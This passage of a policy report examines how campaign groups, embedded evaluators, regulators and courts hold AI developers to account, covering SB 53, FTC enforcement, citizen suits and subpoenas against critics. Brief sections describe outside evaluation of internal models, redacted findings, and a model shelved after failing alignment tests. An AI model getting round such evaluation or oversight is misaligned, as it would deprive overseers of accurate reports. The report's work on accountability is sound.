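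Campaign groups may also learn nothing from whistleblower reports made under SB 53, because those reports are exempt from public records requests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the attorney general will publish annual summaries from 2027, but a group may need the details long before then.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have access to far more information than any campaign group. In February and March 2026, while the Midas Project was using public documents to make its case about GPT-5.3-Codex, METR was studying AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

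Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand and what it understands itself. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

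Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

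OpenAI offers narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public still won't hear about the models outsiders know least about. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

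*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a broader assignment, in which a team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. But the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

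Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Funding could also affect evaluators' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a developer for most of its income may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

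### Incident reports and the companies' own tests

SB 53 requires companies to report incidents whether or not anyone complains, so officials can learn of a serious failure that no victim has noticed. But companies report only after something has gone wrong, and only if they recognise the event as one the law covers. The reports would not include a model that could attack a power grid but hasn't yet tried. OpenAI admitted incidents to California's investigators that it had not made public, which suggests how much a company can withhold when it decides for itself what to disclose.

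A developer can find a problem in its own tests and shelve a model before outsiders know about it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Campaign groups could not have complained about these faults because they had never used the model.

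OpenAI made that decision faster than most regulators respond to complaints, and before any customer could be hurt. But OpenAI had also set the standard, run the tests and judged the results, and it could have lowered the standard instead. Tests can also be dangerous in themselves, as Hugging Face discovered.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What the public learns | Does it need the company's consent? |
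|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society complaint | Faults in products and published documents | Whatever the group publishes | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Problems with internal models and procedures | Conclusions, with some evidence removed | Yes |
| SB 53 incident reports | Serious incidents the company recognises | Anonymised annual totals | No, but the company writes the report |
| The company's own tests | Whatever the company looks for | Whatever the company announces | Yes |

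### What a complaint can still do

A company can't stop a group from filing a complaint, but it can refuse to admit evaluators, choose which ones to admit or let their contracts expire. For example, xAI was not among the four companies in METR's spring study, but groups could still complain about Grok.

Evaluators can only recommend changes, but a complaint can reach an authority with the power to order them. A regulator can demand documents that the company would not show an evaluator, and a judge can issue an order that stays in force even if the company no longer wants to cooperate.

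Groups can also use what evaluators publish. For example, a group could now cite METR's findings to ask California's attorney general whether Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research was misleading under SB 53. The complaint would be weak on the published evidence because the private estimate was also below two, METR agreed that the risk was low, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But outsiders could hardly have raised the question before METR published its review, and the attorney general could demand the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

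## What limits complainants and regulators, and which reforms might help?

Civil society groups depend on officials who can decline to act, companies that hold most of the evidence, and donors who can stop giving. Two reforms have a track record in other fields: a deadline for regulators to answer serious complaints, and a right for groups to sue when officials do nothing. Both need rules that discourage weak cases. These reforms would help less with dangers inside AI companies, because a group still needs evidence before it can complain or sue.

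### The FTC's changing AI policy

A complaint to the FTC may fail because the agency's leadership has changed its view of what the law covers. Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, benefited from such a change. The tool could draft customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr signed a consent order that banned it from offering a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the order. He became chairman in January 2025, and that July the White House told the agency to look for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the FTC cancelled Rytr's order, which had lasted about a year.

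In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners gave the legal reason that the original charges did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers would break the law. They also said the tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. He had a point, since almost any general-purpose AI can help someone lie. But this reasoning is a problem for groups that complain about frontier models, because they mostly warn of misuse that hasn't happened yet.

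The FTC still brings cases against companies that lie about their AI products. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, its head of consumer protection, Mufarrige (2026), gave the example of Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC, the company's own tests had found it right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing. A group that can prove a company's claim is false in this way still has a reasonable chance of interesting the agency.

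In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on political bias in AI. The agency argued that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a developer that secretly steers its systems for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. Both commissioners voted to seek public comment until the end of the month. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes passages in which the FTC warned that steering could be deceptive even if done to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems.

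Campaigners might be able to use this theory for their own purposes. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that users may also expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest, not an advertiser's, and to use their personal information only for the purpose they shared it for. Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, thinks a future commission could build on the statement to police AI companies aggressively. But a clear disclaimer would protect a developer.

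The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vague wording would let officials improperly pressure developers. The FTC had not adopted a final version by late November.

No FTC commissioner is likely to publish a dissent. Campaigners were able to cite the two commissioners who opposed the YouTube settlement, but Moriarty notes that the commission no longer has any members from the opposition party. He also finds it hard to reconcile the new statement with Ferguson's earlier opposition to a case about Snap's chatbot. The FTC never published its complaint against Snap, so outsiders can't tell whether Ferguson was inconsistent.

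The attack on Hugging Face shifted the emphasis again. In September 2026, Ferguson said that companies remain responsible for what their AI agents do (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He still thought it was too early for new laws. Days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR. It had opened the investigation before the attack (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

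*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each in October, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) suggests that this bears out Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. But people at other AI companies had received similar demands, so the evidence that Anthropic faced disproportionate scrutiny is mixed.

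The FTC released an AI company from its order and, within a year, began investigating the leading developers. No civil society complaint is known to have caused either decision.

### Federal efforts to block state laws

When the FTC declines to act, a group can turn to the states, but the Trump administration has tried to limit what the states can do. A bill in Congress would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" rules could also lose some federal broadband money.

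EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order alone cannot do so. The FTC's July proposal calls state laws "impliedly preempted" only to the extent that they conflict with federal rules, and it does not establish that any of them do. Moriarty adds that a developer could obey both the FTC Act and Colorado's original law by disclosing what it had done, which makes a conflict hard to show.

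Federal pressure may weaken state AI laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. EPIC says the new version lacks many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it.

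Congress could override state law, and the leading proposal would directly affect SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft in June. The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California's and New York's frontier laws cover many of these subjects. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so states could presumably still sue under consumer protection law, as California and others have sued OpenAI.

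In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law would. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves that version's chances of passing. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

### A deadline for an answer

Britain requires some regulators to answer complaints from approved consumer bodies. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, organisations such as Which? and Citizens Advice can make a "super-complaint" that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority then has 90 days to say publicly what it will do, if anything, and why.

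Some of these replies have led to new rules, though only years later. In March 2011 Which? complained about the fees that airlines and other companies charged for paying by card. The authority at the time replied in June and recommended a ban on surcharges for debit cards. The government banned excessive card fees from April 2013. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were overcharging loyal customers, and the authority replied within three months. From January 2022 the financial regulator stopped home and motor insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones for the same policy.

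A regulator can also disagree with the complainant. When Which? complained in 2015 about misleading supermarket offers, the authority found some problems but concluded that they were not widespread. Which? had wanted more, but it learned the authority's reasons and could use them to improve its case or take it elsewhere. The FTC often doesn't give EPIC its reasons. At the end of 2025, Britain opened a similar route for online safety complaints to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

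Under the same 90-day deadline, the FTC would have had until 28 January 2026 to answer the groups that wrote on 30 October 2025 to object to Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising. Meta's policy took effect on 16 December, so a deadline for complaints about imminent launches would have to be much shorter.

The main argument against a duty to answer is that it takes staff away from cases the regulator considers more important. A regulator that doesn't want to act can still comply by writing a polite refusal. The FTC also keeps investigations secret partly to protect companies from unproven accusations. Britain reduces these problems by giving the right to a reply only to approved organisations, and only for complaints about a market, so a reply need not accuse any one company. But a government that chooses which groups to approve could leave out its critics.

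### Letting groups sue

A stronger reform is to let groups sue to enforce the law themselves. US environmental statutes have allowed these "citizen suits" since 1970. Under the Clean Water Act, a group must warn the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency 60 days before it sues. It normally can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, or if the violation is entirely in the past. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury, but a group that wins can recover its legal costs.

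These suits succeed partly because polluters must measure and report what they discharge, so a group can often prove a violation from the company's own figures. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a waste company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The US Supreme Court let the case proceed because local people had stopped swimming and fishing in the river out of concern about pollution, and because penalties would deter further violations.

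SB 53 makes developers publish documents that outsiders can check, but it doesn't let outsiders sue. California could let them sue after giving 60 days' notice, which would give the attorney general time to take over a strong case. But OpenAI has released models a month or two apart, so another model could come out during the wait. For some toxic discharges, the Clean Water Act lets groups sue immediately after giving notice, and an AI law could do the same when a release is imminent.

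An AI developer's promise is also harder to enforce than a numerical mercury limit. A judge would have to interpret OpenAI's promise to publish risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and developers facing more lawsuits might make their promises even vaguer. Citizen suits would therefore work better if the law specified what a safety framework must contain, but they could still be slow. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over air pollution from a Texas plant in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty only in December 2024.

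Business groups object that private enforcement attracts lawyers who are looking for settlements. The rules on notice and money affect how likely that is.

| Law | Who can sue | Notice | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | People the violation affects, and groups that represent them | Usually 60 days | Penalties to the US Treasury, legal costs to a winning plaintiff |
| California's Proposition 65 | Anyone acting in the public interest | 60 days | A quarter of penalties to the plaintiff, plus legal costs |
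| Illinois's biometric privacy law | People whose data a company mishandled | None | Damages to those people, plus legal costs |

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. By the attorney general's count, businesses paid about $26 million in 688 private settlements in 2017, and lawyers' fees and costs made up about three quarters of that amount. Some cases have been hard to defend as protecting the public. One group sued coffee sellers in 2010 over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. It won a ruling in 2018 that coffee needed a cancer warning, but the state exempted coffee the next year after concluding that it posed no significant cancer risk.

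Proposition 65 has also changed products. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 businesses, and most said the law had led their companies to reformulate products. Companies that agree to an interview may not be typical, but a count of settlements does not measure this benefit.

Illinois's biometric law shows how quickly damages can grow. It sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan of an employee's fingerprint could be a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated it might owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. Legislators changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once.

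Texas has a biometric law similar to the one in Illinois, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The law took effect in 2009, and the state didn't bring its first case until 2022. That case, against Meta, ended two years later in a $1.4 billion settlement, more than double the $650 million Facebook had paid to settle a private suit in Illinois. Public enforcement can be very powerful once it begins, but in Texas that took 13 years. Private plaintiffs began enforcing the Illinois law much earlier, and the ACLU used it to sue Clearview.

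An AI law could avoid the worst incentives by copying the Clean Water Act's notice period and sending all penalties to the state. Lawyers could still earn fees from trivial cases, so judges would need the power to refuse them.

### Money, expertise and data

A right to sue is of little use to a group that can't afford a case. EPIC typically runs on a few million dollars a year. The Idaho Medicaid case took the lawyers 2,000 hours, and it concerned a formula far simpler than a frontier model. Congress gave the FTC about $426 million for all its work in 2024, less than Meta took in on an average day. Meta spent about $24 million that year on federal lobbying alone.

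Regulators can be short of specialists too. Raji and colleagues cite a 2022 bill that would have created 75 FTC positions because the agency lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, but Congress did not pass it.

Fee recovery helps a group that wins its case, since the company reimburses the group's legal fees. But the money arrives years after the group has spent it, and a group that loses gets nothing. Fee recovery also doesn't pay for complaints to regulators or for the testing that uncovers a fault.

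Courts sometimes give groups part of a settlement when the sum is too small to divide among millions of users. In 2011, a judge approved an $8.5 million settlement of a private lawsuit over Google Buzz and awarded EPIC $500,000 of it. Such awards can pay for later complaints, but critics object that the money belongs to the users. In another $8.5 million Google settlement, users were to get nothing, while more than $5 million went to six organisations, including universities where the plaintiffs' lawyers had studied. The US Supreme Court sent that case back in 2019 without deciding whether such arrangements are fair.

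Groups also need data that they can't buy. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and a national authority must approve them. Campaign groups can qualify only if they do scientific research. The procedure for internal data began in October 2025, so it has had little time to produce results. The law also gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

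A similar right for AI might let researchers check a sample of chatbot conversations for rare medical errors, but it would also expose very private conversations to more people. The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows the risk, because an academic psychologist collected the data behind it. Researchers could instead analyse the records on the company's systems without taking copies, though they would then depend on the company to provide complete records.

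### Subpoenas, lawsuits and investigations aimed at critics

Groups that complain about powerful companies may face legal demands from them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. They included Encode and the Midas Project, both later involved in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. At the time, OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics.

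Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53. He denied that Musk had funded the group. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's position in the case, and that such subpoenas are normal in litigation. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, since he runs a competitor, but why it needed messages about a state bill is less clear. Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over documents and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. No court is known to have ruled on whether the subpoenas were retaliation.

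X went further in July 2023 and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform after Musk bought it. X accused the group of collecting data in violation of X's terms of service and of costing the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The group said X was trying to silence it. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed.

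The federal government later made a similar complaint about the group. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on its British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

A regulator's demand for information can burden a group as much as a lawsuit. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in 2023 that X had shown companies' adverts next to pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the agency's requests included the group's budgets, its studies of social media advertising,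 and the data and code needed to repeat those studies.

Media Matters sued in June, saying the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* quotes the trial judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, who called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation" and blocked the FTC's demand. The FTC warned that her order could endanger government investigations more broadly, but the appeals court voted 2 to 1 not to suspend the order. According to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, the dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

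The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 and asked the court to dismiss its appeal, saying a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issue. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid losing, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Media Matters had won in practice, but few other groups can expect the same result. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, says federal courts almost never block such a demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

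A 2026 Supreme Court ruling may make such challenges easier. The court sided with an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that wanted to contest a state subpoena in federal court, and Media Matters argued that the decision supported its own case (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). The same protection can evidently help groups on opposite sides of politics. The centre's subpoena had come from Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, who now represents the nonprofits trying to halt frontier AI.

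No public evidence suggests that the FTC's current investigation of METR is retaliatory, and METR may simply have useful information about the companies it evaluates. Still, answering a long federal demand could be a heavy burden for a nonprofit.

Many US states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which use the cost of litigation to silence critics. In California, someone sued over public speech can ask for early dismissal. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and most demands for documents stop. A defendant whose request succeeds can recover legal fees. Judge Breyer used this law to dismiss most of X's claims.

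Anti-SLAPP laws leave large gaps. Congress has not passed a federal version, and federal courts in Texas don't apply that state's law, so Media Matters could not use it when X sued there. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the group had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months. The laws also don't stop government demands or subpoenas in someone else's lawsuit. A group can ask a judge to cancel or narrow those, but it has to pay a lawyer to do so.

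Stronger protection could block legitimate claims, because an injured person may have to produce evidence before getting access to the other side's documents. Companies can also exploit the law. California narrowed its statute in 2003 after businesses had used it against consumer lawsuits. A narrower reform would require anyone who subpoenas a nonprofit critic to show a judge why each request is relevant before the group has to respond. This requirement would have allowed OpenAI's question about Musk but probably not its request for messages about SB 53.

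### Who chooses the causes?

Nobody elects campaign groups, and the people they claim to speak for usually can't dismiss their leaders. Because these groups need money, they have a reason to choose causes that donors care about. A shocking story about one child may attract more support than one about a hiring program that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants. If regulators mostly respond to complaints, they can end up adopting the donors' priorities.

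Donors may also have a commercial interest. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its pause letter shortly before launching his own AI company. The institute received far more in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Neither gift shows that the institute's arguments are wrong, but one wealthy donor can give a concern much more prominence than thousands of people with little money can.

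Groups can reply that they only request action, and that a regulator or judge decides, usually after hearing from the company. Evidence such as a chat log is also no less accurate because of who paid to collect it, and companies lobby for their own interests too, generally with much more money. These arguments defend any single complaint well but are weaker as a defence of the overall choice of subjects, since an investigator working on one complaint can't work on another.

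Regulators can correct for this by keeping some staff for problems that nobody has complained about. Groups could help by publishing their main funders, so that officials know when a competitor may benefit from a complaint. But the cases of Media Matters and the pregnancy centre show why donors may want to stay anonymous. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their largest donors, partly because it might deter people from giving. A group could instead state in each complaint whether it has taken money from a competitor of the company or from that competitor's owners, which would reveal less about its donors but still give officials the most relevant information.
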